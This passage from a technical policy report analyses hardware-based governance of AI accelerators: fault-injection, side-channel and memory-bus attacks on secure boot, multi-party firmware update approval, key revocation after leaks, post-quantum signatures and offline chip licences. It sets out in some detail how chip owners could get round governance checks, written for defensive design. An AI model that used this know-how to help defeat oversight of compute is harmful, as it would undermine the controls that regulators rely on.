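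| Fault injection during the signature check | The circuit board and equipment that disturbs the chip | Partly, because someone has to work on each board | Repeated checks; sensors for abnormal voltage or timing |
| Side channel | Software on the same machine, or probes near the chip | Mainly if chips share a key | Code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets; added noise; a separate key for each chip |
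| Physical access to memory links | The inside of the server, often with control of its operating system | Machine by machine, though a stolen attestation key can vouch for other machines | Encryption that also detects changes; memory inside the package; a secure enclosure |

Software bugs are the most serious weakness when the owner has a large fleet. The signature check doesn't help, because the flawed firmware carries Nvidia's real signature. Nvidia can issue a fix, but the owner may prefer the old version, so rollback protection must also work. A bug in the boot ROM is worse because nobody can change that code after manufacture. In 2018, researchers disclosed one in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo could correct new consoles but not the millions it had already sold, and many owners used the flaw to run their own software.

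In a fault injection attack, the attacker makes a chip briefly misbehave while it runs a correct program. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common version, in which a disturbance to the chip's voltage makes it accept firmware with an invalid signature. The usual defence is to repeat important steps and compare the results. As an invented example, suppose a disturbance gets past a single check 1% of the time and the attacker can try every 10 seconds. The attack then takes about 17 minutes on average. If the chip runs the check three times and the attacker has to get past each one separately, the chance of success per attempt falls to one in a million and the average time rises to almost four months. Real repetitions are less independent because one long disturbance might affect all three checks, so designers add random delays between them.

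Fault injection can also be easier to scale than it seems. Hackers used it against the Xbox 360 in 2011, and sellers soon offered small add-on boards that repeated the disturbance every time the console started. Someone still had to install each board, but they didn't need to be an expert. An accelerator is much harder to attack than a games console, but it is also worth about a hundred times as much.

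A side-channel attack can reveal a key without altering the chip. Each GPU has its own identity key, so an attacker would have to repeat the measurement on every chip it wanted to impersonate. Nvidia has addressed some of the software-based attacks. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing deliberately restricts precise timers and performance counters, which made their own measurements harder, though these restrictions don't stop an attacker who can place a probe next to the chip.

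Recent attention has focused on memory links. In 2025, researchers showed that cheap hardware attached to a server's memory could defeat the latest trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that the attack could also break Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those environments. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD ruled out any mitigation for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SecurityWeek also reported that, after a similar attack on older memory, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

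Intel's advice makes sense for a bank renting servers from a reputable cloud company, but it has no value when the person guarding the server is the attacker. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the newest attack also requires control of the operating system, but an owner already has that. The results also undercut Nvidia's white paper, which two months earlier had listed leaks from this type of memory connection among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should prevent.

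A governance design could avoid part of this problem by having the GPU report directly to an outside verifier, without relying on secrets in the server's CPU. The GPU's memory is inside its package, where the cheap attack hardware of 2025 can't reach it.

### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification targets software bugs by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every input the proof covers, whereas testing tries only some inputs. For secure boot, a specification might require that the processor runs an image only if its signature is valid and its version number is at least as high as the stored one. Engineers write this rule in a precise language, and a proof tool checks that no path through the code breaks it.

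Nvidia has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that comes with tools for proving properties of code. Engineers can use SPARK to prove that a program never writes outside its allotted memory, which rules out one of the most common causes of security holes. With more work, they can also prove that a function does what its specification requires. Nertney and Mandakolathur name formal verification, along with code that nobody can change, as the foundation of a root of trust. They don't list which firmware Nvidia has verified or which properties it has proved, and Petrie and Aarne say only that the security logic on Nvidia's small control processors "appears to be formally verified".

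A proof covers only the properties in its specification. If the engineers leave the version number out of the specification, the tool will approve a boot program that accepts every old release. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the processor carries out each instruction. Fault injection breaks the assumption about the processor, so a verified signature check can still accept a bad signature. Most proofs don't cover information leaked through power use or emissions, and none helps if someone steals Nvidia's signing key.

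Engineers have verified only small pieces of code, mainly because it takes so much work. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. To save work, engineers can prove something narrower, such as that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee would be useful, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, or show that the program computes the right answer.

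If AI models made proofs much easier to write, Nvidia could verify far more of its firmware, including the large GSP program that manages the GPU. This would be worth doing even though it wouldn't prevent physical attacks, because software bugs are the easiest weakness to exploit across a fleet. Outsiders would still have to trust Nvidia's claims about the verification while the source code stays secret. An independent auditor with access to the code could check the proofs, rebuild the firmware and compare its hash with the one in the GPU's attestation report.

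## Updating governance firmware remotely

Engineers will need to change governance firmware after customers have bought the chips, to fix bugs, reflect any changes in the law, and handle new kinds of workload. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to one or more of several separate neural networks. A chip running one of those networks cannot easily detect that it is part of a larger system, so a firmware limit on model size would have to account for this.

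The channel that delivers these changes is the most valuable target in the system. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz point out in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* that a firmware update is by definition remote code execution. Whoever controls the channel can replace the usage meter or licence check on every chip, at almost no cost per chip. The owner might want to do this to escape the rules, and a rival government might want to do it to shut down the owner's chips or spy on them. The update process therefore has to prevent the owner from tampering with the rules, while also protecting the owner from whoever writes the updates.

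Many devices use signed updates with rollback protection. For AI chips, approval by several parties and forced updates to governance rules are still proposals.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose seven parties share control of a fleet's firmware and any five can approve an update. Engineers have found a bug in version 11 and written version 12. A sound update would have nine steps:

1. The engineers compile version 12, publish it with its source code, and write a manifest, a short file that lists the firmware's hash, size, version number and intended device. The approvers rebuild the firmware from the source and compare hashes. If they skip this, malware on an engineer's computer could add code before anyone signs, and every later check would succeed.
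2. At least five approvers sign the manifest. In a similar proposal, *Governable AI* (2025), each signer's private key stays inside a USB device that receives only a hash to sign. If one signature were enough, a single stolen key could rewrite the rules.
3. The files travel to the owner by any route. If they never arrive, the bug stays. The signatures expose any alteration, so a hacked download server can do no worse than withhold the update, but the owner can withhold it too.
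4. The chip copies the files into protected memory and checks the signatures there. Without this check, the owner could install anything. If the chip checked files in memory that the server can write to, the owner could swap them between the check and the installation.
5. The chip compares the version number and intended device with its own records. Without the version check, the owner could later reinstall version 11. Without the device check, firmware for another model could leave the chip inoperable.
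6. The chip writes version 12 to a spare storage slot. If it overwrote version 11 instead, a power cut halfway through could leave it with no working firmware.
7. The chip restarts on version 12 as a trial and returns to version 11 if the new one fails. Without a trial, one defective release could disable the fleet.
8. After a successful trial, the chip raises its rollback counter, the lowest version it will accept, to 12. If it never did this, the owner could go back to version 11. If it did this before the trial, a chip with a defective version 12 would reject version 11 as well.
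9. The chip attests that it is running version 12. Otherwise, a regulator would have only the owner's word for it.

The trial and the spare slot keep devices working when an update fails. Arm's *Security Risk Assessment* of its own update interface warns that rollback protection makes a device fragile unless it also has a trial state. On a governance chip, however, a hostile owner who prefers version 11 could exploit the trial by cutting the power each time, so that version 12 never appears to work. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) allows a device to fall back to older firmware after a failure, but notes that this doesn't suit every system and that trusted execution environments may require a new installation instead. As a compromise, a governance chip could allow the fallback only until its current licence runs out.

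### What the approval check counts

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the k-of-n check, which requires valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. The program receives the firmware file, a set of signatures labelled with the signers' names, and a list of authorised signers with their public keys. It computes the file's hash, then goes through the signatures in turn. It skips any signer who is not on the list or has already been counted, and checks each remaining signature against its signer's public key. Once it has counted valid signatures from k different signers, it approves the update. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

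Counting signers rather than signatures stops one party from getting five votes by submitting the same signature five times. Each signer on the list also needs a different public key. If two shared one, whoever held the matching private key would get two votes.

This check only establishes that enough parties approved a file. It would accept either version 11 or version 12, and it would also accept firmware for the wrong chip. In a full system, the parties would sign the manifest, which contains the firmware's hash, and the chip would also check the version and intended device.

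The manifest also needs an expiry date. Suppose a chip has been offline since version 8, and someone offers it version 10, which is newer but has a known flaw. The version check succeeds even though version 12 is available. An expiry date would stop this if the chip had a reliable clock. If the user is the attacker, Moran and colleagues suggest checking the time with a trusted server, but a chip with no internet connection can't do that.

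Petrie and Aarne also suggest different voting thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing one number within a fixed range might need fewer votes. The chip can enforce this because it can check whether the new number is within the range. A lower threshold for urgent security fixes would be much harder to enforce, because bug fixes and rule changes are both new code and the chip can't distinguish between them.

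### Choosing five of seven

Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker needs k keys to forge an approval. The group can lose n − k keys and still approve updates, and n − k + 1 parties can block an update.

| Rule | Keys an attacker needs | Keys the group can lose | Parties needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

If an update needs signatures from five of seven parties, any three can hold up an urgent patch. If two parties have already lost their keys, any one of the remaining five can. But any two groups of five share at least three members, so two conflicting updates can both be approved only if at least three parties sign both. A three-of-seven rule would let two separate groups sign rival firmware.

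Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mainly consider a small group of major states or blocs that must all agree to an update. This makes it hard to turn the rules against any one of them, but the approver most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can be. They expect major states to demand a veto under a voting system too. If an update needs k of n votes, they say a state needs n − k votes to veto it, but the correct number is n − k + 1. For example, when five of seven votes are required, the other five can still approve an update if two refuse, so a state would need three votes to block it.

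Dividing the votes this way can have odd results. If two rival states had three votes each and a group of smaller states had one, every update would need both rivals' approval, and the smaller states' vote would never affect the outcome. Each rival could also veto security patches, since the chip can't distinguish them from new rules.

### Voluntary and enforced updates

The simplest policy is to publish each update and let owners decide whether to install it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient if the chips only attest to how their owners use them. The attestation includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject evidence from a version with a known flaw.

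Voluntary updates don't guarantee that everyone follows a new rule. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly delays installing stricter firmware until other states have installed it. Rollback protection then prevents the others from reinstalling the old version, so only the state that waited can still break the new rule.

To enforce updates, Petrie and Aarne would write a minimum firmware version into each licence. The guarantee processor, which checks the rules, would stop the accelerator if its licence had expired or the installed version was below the minimum. For example, if a chip received a 90-day licence the day before engineers released version 12, its owner could keep running the flawed version 11 for another 89 days. The next licence would require version 12. With 90-day licences, chips could run a flawed version for up to 90 days after the fix, or 45 days on average if the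 fleet's renewal dates are spread evenly.

Seven-day licences would cut the longest delay to a week, but owners would have to renew about 13 times as often. Either limit fails if the authority issues licences in advance, because an owner could store old ones that still allow version 11.

Another option is to put the expiry date in the firmware itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months and letting later updates change the interval. Aarne and Petrie would start with perhaps one month, so that engineers could fix early bugs quickly, and lengthen the interval as the firmware matured. But if the approvers couldn't agree on the next version in time, every chip would shut down. An approver that had secretly removed the restrictions from its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next version.

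Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current version. If that fraction is too small, a few approvers could publicly support version 12 while secretly extending version 11 for their own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that version 12 existed. A fraction that is too large would let a few approvers shut down the fleet by refusing an extension. With seven approvers and a threshold of four, either abuse would take four approvers. With three approvers and a majority threshold, two could threaten to shut down the third's chips.

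They also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a secure device that records what it has signed and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the device's details to further research.

### Reaching air-gapped sites

Some sensitive data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Someone can still carry updates in on a memory stick, and the format that Moran and colleagues describe can pack the manifest and firmware into a single file for this purpose. If each licence were a kilobyte, licences for 100,000 chips would take up only 100 megabytes.

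Carrying in a memory stick is easy every three months but a nuisance every week, and each delivery gives an insider a chance to carry something out. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. It could be an optical fibre with a transmitter outside the site and only a receiver inside. Licences could then arrive as often as needed without giving anyone a way to send model weights out over the same link.

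The diode also keeps attestation reports from leaving the site. Enforcement can still work, because the chip compares its firmware with the minimum version in the licence and doesn't need to send anything back. A regulator that wants proof of the installed version would need someone to carry the signed report out, probably after the site's own staff had inspected it.

A data diode doesn't protect the site from a harmful update. A military laboratory would be bringing code its rivals had helped approve into one of its most secret facilities. It would want time to read the source code and rebuild the firmware before installing the update, which is a good reason not to make the licence period too short.

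### Changing who may approve updates

The list of approvers will eventually change, since a treaty may gain members or an agency may lose its key (the next section covers stolen keys). Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the list or the number of votes required. Under a five-of-seven rule, though, five parties could remove the other two, whose chips would still have to obey whatever rules the five approved next.

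A higher threshold for changes to the list would help, but the code that counts signatures is itself firmware. If an ordinary update could replace that code, five parties could install a version that ignored the higher threshold. The chip would need to keep the counting code in a protected area that ordinary updates can't change. Requiring six of the seven signatures would let the group replace a single lost key, which would be impossible if all seven were required.

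The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software securely, requires a new list of top-level keys to be signed by enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones. The old keys authorise the change, and the new signatures show that the incoming keys work. Under this rule, an air-gapped accelerator, like any computer that has been offline, would have to install every list it missed, in order, because it needs the keys in each list to check the next.

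Some governments may also want assurance about what future approvers can do. In David Dalrymple's original flexHEG vision, each set of rules would limit later ones, for example by preventing an update that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded in their 2025 overview that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" in a formal language. They would then have to write the bottom layer of firmware correctly the first time, because nobody could update it.

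A ratchet, which only lets rules become more permissive, would be simpler. Aarne and Petrie note that voluntary updates have much the same effect, because owners can refuse any version that restricts them further. But owners can also refuse updates that fix security flaws.

### A baseline that nobody can revoke

Enforced updates give the approvers the power to shut down chips by withholding signatures. A baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that a chip returns to when its licence or firmware expires and that nobody can take away, would limit this power. The baseline might allow any computation on clusters too small to be dangerous, or allow specific models that the authorities had signed as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights and think it would make states more willing to accept k-of-n voting, since a state that lost a vote could still use its chips for some work.

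An irrevocable baseline can't reliably be patched without the owner's help. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips with slow connections to the outside, but a bug lets the owner get around the limit on connection speed. An owner with 96,000 chips could let the licences expire, connect 1,500 of these clusters and train a large model. The approvers could publish a fix and make it the minimum version in new licences, but this wouldn't affect an owner who no longer needed a licence. If the approvers could force the fix onto the chips, they could also remove the baseline.

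Very small baseline code would be easier to prove correct, but even correct code could enforce a limit that becomes unsafe. Better algorithms might make a 64-chip cluster dangerous in a few years, or researchers might discover that a model on the approved list can do more harm than expected. A stricter baseline reduces these risks, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a baseline that allows too little is almost the same as having none.

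Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be technically very hard to build into early flexHEG devices and could be added later. Waiting seems sensible. Until then, letting a majority extend the current firmware would give some protection against a shutdown, and the approvers could still patch all the code that enforces the rules.

### What existing standards assume about the owner

Most of the steps in a sound update come from established practice, which generally assumes that the owner wants a secure device. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes how to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover from them. Manufacturers can use the guidelines to build better protections, and administrators and users can use them to decide what to buy. An earlier NIST publication, *BIOS Protection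 Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid), addresses malicious software that alters a server's start-up firmware.

NIST's original guidelines for PC start-up firmware recommended rollback protection but did not require it, according to an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*. Making it optional is sensible when an administrator may need to undo a bad update, but rollback protection must be mandatory on a governance chip.

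The Internet Engineering Task Force's SUIT working group develops standards for updating software on small connected devices. Its manifest format, still a draft in June 2026, supports multiple signatures, version counters and spare slots, so it could carry much of the information a governance update needs. However, the group's threat model excludes physical access. Under that model, any change to a device's behaviour that the owner or operator hasn't approved is also a threat, and an enforced governance update could be such a change.

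Arm considers stronger attackers, including people who use fault injection to get past a signature check, but excludes those who open the chip and edit its circuits. It also excludes attacks that stop the update process. For a governance chip, that leaves out the easiest form of resistance, refusing the update.

The Update Framework comes closest to the k-of-n proposals. It supports signature thresholds and puts expiry dates on its metadata, so a computer can detect that someone is withholding new releases. But these checks normally run on the user's own machine for the user's benefit, and a user who doesn't want an update can remove them. A governance chip would have to run below full performance once its licence expired and prevent its owner from removing the check.

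## Revoking keys and replacing broken cryptography

A thief with the right private key can sign a malicious update that passes every signature check. Designers therefore need a way to make chips stop accepting a stolen key, even if the chips are offline or their owners want the thief to succeed.

### Four kinds of key

A governance chip would depend on four kinds of key. The manufacturer's root key certifies the others and is needed so rarely that it can stay offline in a vault. Firmware signing keys are for approving code, and licence issuer keys are for approving use of the chip. Each chip has its own device key, which it uses to sign attestation reports.

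| Stolen key | What a thief could do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer root key | Certify new signing keys, or invent identities for chips that don't exist | Every chip that depends on that root, possibly over several generations |
| Firmware signing key | Sign altered firmware, including firmware with no licence check | Usually a whole product line |
| Licence issuer key | Issue unlimited licences | Every chip that accepts the key |
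| Device key | Impersonate one chip in attestation | One |

A k-of-n rule would make the first three thefts harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also proposes different licence keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 50,000 of them. This only helps if the issuer stores the keys separately, since a thief who found all 20 together could affect every chip. The issuer also needs backups, even though each is another copy that could be stolen, because losing every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it.

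### Retiring a key with fuses

Caliptra shows how a chip can retire a key. It is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for data-centre chips. Ansari notes that flexHEG's designers recommend Caliptra or a similar project, OpenTitan, for the guarantee processor.

Under Caliptra's specification, the chip's fuses store a hash of a list of the manufacturer's public keys. Each firmware file includes the list, and the start-up code hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. The list has room for four conventional elliptic-curve keys and 32 newer hash-based keys. Each key has its own revocation fuse. To retire key 1, the manufacturer signs a new release with key 2, and firmware on the chip then burns the fuse for key 1. From the next restart, the chip rejects everything signed with key 1, including the manufacturer's old releases.

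A mistake in burning a fuse is permanent, and a manufacturer that has retired three of its four elliptic-curve keys has no spare left. Caliptra only reads the fuses and relies on other firmware on the chip to burn them, so an owner who wants to keep using a stolen key can refuse the firmware release that would retire it.

Raising the minimum version number is a weaker tool, because anyone who steals a current signing key can put any version number on a forged file. Caliptra's version counter also has only 128 fuse bits and uses one for each increase, so monthly increases would exhaust it in under 11 years and weekly ones in about two and a half.

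### Lists, expiry dates and recalls

A verifier can keep a list of revoked certificates and reject attestation reports that depend on them. This works well for a stolen device key, because the verifier can block one chip without changing anything on it. But the list doesn't change what the chip itself accepts, so it can't stop a chip from running forged firmware or using a forged licence.

If someone steals the root key, the verifier has to stop accepting all certificates issued under that root, including those of honest chips. The manufacturer could issue new certificates under a new root without touching the chips, provided it had a reliable record of their public keys from before the theft. Without that record, it couldn't distinguish real chips from ones the thief had invented.

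Short-lived certificates and licences expire on their own, so nobody has to deliver a revocation notice, but an outage at the issuer can stop honest owners' chips from working.

The last resort is a physical recall. If the compromised key is part of the silicon, the manufacturer has to replace the chip itself. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. An owner who benefits from the stolen key also has no reason to return the chips.

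### Chips that never receive the notice

*Embedded Off-Switches* argues that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. A revocation notice can't reliably reach such a chip either. The chip will accept the old key indefinitely unless its permission to run expires, and the owner must not be able to reset whatever determines when it expires.

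Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among flexHEG's requirements. An ordinary computer clock uses a battery and a quartz crystal outside the chip, so an owner could reset the date by removing the battery or slow the clock by fitting a slower crystal. The off-switch design counts operations instead of using a clock. Its allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls as the chip works, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the power. Because the counter measures work rather than time, a licence meant for 30 days of continuous use would last 60 days on a chip that was idle half the time.

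Licence expiry alone doesn't stop a thief who has the licence issuer key, because the thief can issue a new licence whenever the old one runs out. The issuer's authority has to expire too. For example, the root key could certify each issuer key for 90 days, and the chip would check both the certificate and the licence. A chip without a clock could accept three 30-day licences under one certificate and then require a newer certificate.

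The chip's count of licences has to survive a power cut. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests storing it in antifuses, tiny links that conduct permanently once programmed, and estimates that 2,000 of them would be enough for daily licences over five years. Programming them takes a high voltage from outside the circuit block, and the owner might cut that supply. The chip should therefore confirm that it has recorded a licence before accepting it.

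### From theft to the last exposed chip

In a hypothetical case, a thief steals a key on day 0, the authorities discover the theft on day 40, and from day 50 every new licence requires firmware that retires the stolen key. The example assumes that licence renewals are spread evenly across the fleet.

| Event | 30-day licences | 180-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen firmware key: half the fleet has updated or stopped | Day 65 | Day 140 |
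| Stolen firmware key: the last chip has updated or stopped | Day 80 | Day 230 |
| Stolen issuer key with a 90-day certificate: the last forged licence expires | Day 120 | Day 270 |
| Stolen issuer key with no expiry date | Never | Never |

The third row assumes that the certificate began on the day of the theft and that the thief issued a final licence on day 90. If the chip ended every licence when the issuer's certificate expired, both figures would fall to day 90. Discovering the theft sooner wouldn't change either figure for an offline chip whose owner was working with the thief.

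The firmware rows also assume that the licence check isn't part of the firmware the thief can sign. If it is, an owner working with the thief can remove it, so the code or circuit that enforces expiry needs separate keys or has to be unchangeable.

### Leaks at Nvidia, MSI and other PC makers

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Nvidia had used the certificates to sign Windows drivers, not GPU firmware. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates to keep old hardware working. Criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware. Microsoft later added them to its driver blocklist, which has been on by default in Windows 11 since late 2022.

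The 2023 leak at the Taiwanese computer maker MSI was harder to repair. A ransomware group published stolen files, in which the security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for PCs. The computer maker burns a hash of its key permanently into the machine's fuses, so MSI couldn't revoke the Boot Guard keys on machines it had already sold. It advised customers to download firmware only from its official website, which protects honest owners but doesn't stop an owner who wants to install altered firmware. New models can use new keys, but the affected machines remain exposed until their owners scrap them.

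Binarly disclosed another case, PKfail, in July 2024. The firmware supplier AMI had given PC makers a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and some shipped it as the top key for Secure Boot in more than 200 models. Someone had put its private key in a public code repository in December 2022. Manufacturers could replace the key with a firmware update, but each had to release its own and each owner had to install it. Two months after the disclosure, about 8% of the firmware files submitted to Binarly's scanner still contained test keys.

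PKfail also suggests that 40 days is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to discover a theft, since about 19 months passed between the leak and the public warning. With a delay that long, shortening licences from 180 days to 30 would reduce the total exposure by only about a fifth.

### When the algorithm fails

Replacing a key doesn't help if someone breaks the algorithm behind it. An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could forge signatures for every key of that type, including the spares.

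The main version of the off-switch is badly exposed to this because neither its public keys nor its signature-checking circuit can ever be replaced. The circuit checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and the keys are part of the chip's wiring. This design prevents anyone from changing the keys after manufacture, and the chip stores no secret that could be stolen.

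*Embedded Off-Switches* therefore proposes putting several types of block on each chip, each type with a different algorithm. An attacker who broke ECDSA would still have to defeat the other types. One type uses AES-256, a symmetric cipher, so the chip and the licence issuer share a secret key. If each of 10,000 blocks had its own 256-bit key, the issuer would need to store 320 kilobytes per chip, or 320 gigabytes for a million chips. Anyone who stole that database could forge licences for all the AES blocks in the fleet.

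Another type uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits. The paper estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would then take about a year at one attempt per second. That estimate is too high if the block picks new positions after every failed attempt. The attacker knows half the requested bits on average and guesses half of the others correctly, so the chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. Guessing at the same rate would therefore take about 20 days per block, although the attacker would have to succeed on every block of this type.

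If the algorithm behind a chip's device key is broken, anyone can forge the chip's attestation reports. A chip that stores a random secret can derive a new key for a different algorithm, if its firmware supports one, and sign the new key with the old one. The owner has to do this before the old algorithm is broken, because afterwards anyone could forge that signature.

### Signatures for a quantum computer

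A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary chips but rely on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to replacing the vulnerable algorithms and treats code signing separately from network protocols.

An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, once the encryption is broken, but a forged firmware signature is useful only while some chip still accepts the key. If accelerators bought in 2027 are retired after about three years, many will be out of use by 2030, but smuggled chips may stay in use much longer.

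Hash-based signatures suit secure boot because they need only a secure hash function, which secure boot already uses. In the simplest version, the signer creates two secret numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hashes of all the numbers as the public key. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the public key. Signing a second message would reveal more of the numbers, which a forger could combine to sign a different message, so each set of numbers is safe to use only once.

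LMS, the hash-based scheme in Caliptra, combines many of these sets under one public key. With Caliptra's settings, each key can sign 32,768 times, which is plenty for firmware, but a single round of licences for 100,000 chips would need four keys. The signer must never reuse a set, even after restoring a backup. OpenTitan supports SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that doesn't require tracking used sets but has much larger signatures.

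ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures, is more practical for licences because it has no such limit. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA. If each of 10,000 off-switch blocks needed its own signature, one renewal would grow from 640 kilobytes to about 24 megabytes per chip. Renewing all the licences at an air-gapped site with 100,000 chips would take about 2.4 terabytes.

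### The December 2026 disclosures

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws are mathematical, so fixing one piece of software wouldn't remove them. The companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

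They did not name the weakened algorithms or publish their methods, so chip designers can't tell from the statement whether ECDSA is affected or what resources an attack would require. This makes it hard to choose an algorithm that will be fixed in silicon for the life of a chip.

The US government had already called for a faster transition. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems on 2 December to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency also warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Such equipment could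 include accelerators that can only ever check ECDSA signatures.

Anthropic had also published results on lattices, which the two companies describe as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these results do not break lattice-based cryptography. A group of cryptographers reached a similar conclusion in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack needs a quantum computer, and even 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical.

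The new attack matters because the computation it requires grows more slowly than cryptographers expected as n, one dimension of the lattice problem, increases. ML-DSA keeps n fixed at 256 and gets stronger by adding more components, so the result doesn't translate directly into a practical attack. CIRG still expects improvements soon. It recommends continuing the transition, choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining algorithms based on different mathematics, and making each one quick to replace.

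Newer algorithms can fail suddenly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, but a chip maker that had built it into silicon could not have removed it.

### What to fix in silicon

Caliptra's second version requires two valid signatures on its firmware, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum, so if one algorithm fails, the other still protects the chip. But the start-up code that checks the signatures is permanent, so it can't add a third algorithm.

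The best compromise is probably to put a hash-based check in the permanent start-up code and leave the licence algorithm in firmware. The manufacturer could then use an ordinary signed update to replace ML-DSA. However, whoever controls the firmware keys could also remove the licence check, which is the risk that *Embedded Off-Switches* tries to avoid. A few hardwired blocks of different types could limit the damage from a stolen firmware key, as long as their licences were signed with separate keys.

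If the permanent part fails, the only remedy is new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on it. Replacing a broken algorithm built into silicon could take about as long.

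## Offline licences and off-switches built into the chip

An offline licence allows an AI chip to do a fixed amount of work, like credit on a prepaid phone. When it runs out, the owner has to ask an issuer, such as a government agency, for more. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the licence is a small signed file that can arrive by any route. The scheme is still at the proposal stage. The RAND team proposed it for AI chips in January 2024, and three months later Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update.

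### From request to countdown

RAND's scheme has three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as licences, meters and throttling actions. The licence states an allowance, the meter tracks how much of it the chip has used, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when nothing is left. Petrie puts all three in firmware. In one variant of the design, they would work as follows:

1. When the chip starts up or runs out of allowance, it produces a request containing its identity number and a fresh random number.
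2. The owner passes the request to the issuer. Someone could carry it out of an air-gapped site on a memory stick.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that repeats both numbers and states an allowance.
4. The licence travels back to the chip by any route.
5. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which is part of the firmware, and compares both numbers with its request.
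6. The chip adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero, it stops and produces a new request.

The identity number stops one licence from unlocking thousands of chips, and the random number stops the owner from loading the same licence again every month.

Petrie's basic version uses a serial number instead of a random number. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. The issuer can then send several licences at once, and the chip can move from one to the next without waiting. However, the chip now needs to keep a record of used licences, and the owner must not be able to alter that record.

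The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's circuits. An H100 runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under a week. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long a chip is in use. The RAND team listed other quantities a meter could track, including energy, arithmetic operations, and data sent to memory or to other chips. These could support narrower rules. For example, a limit on data sent between chips would mainly affect work spread across many chips, such as large training runs.

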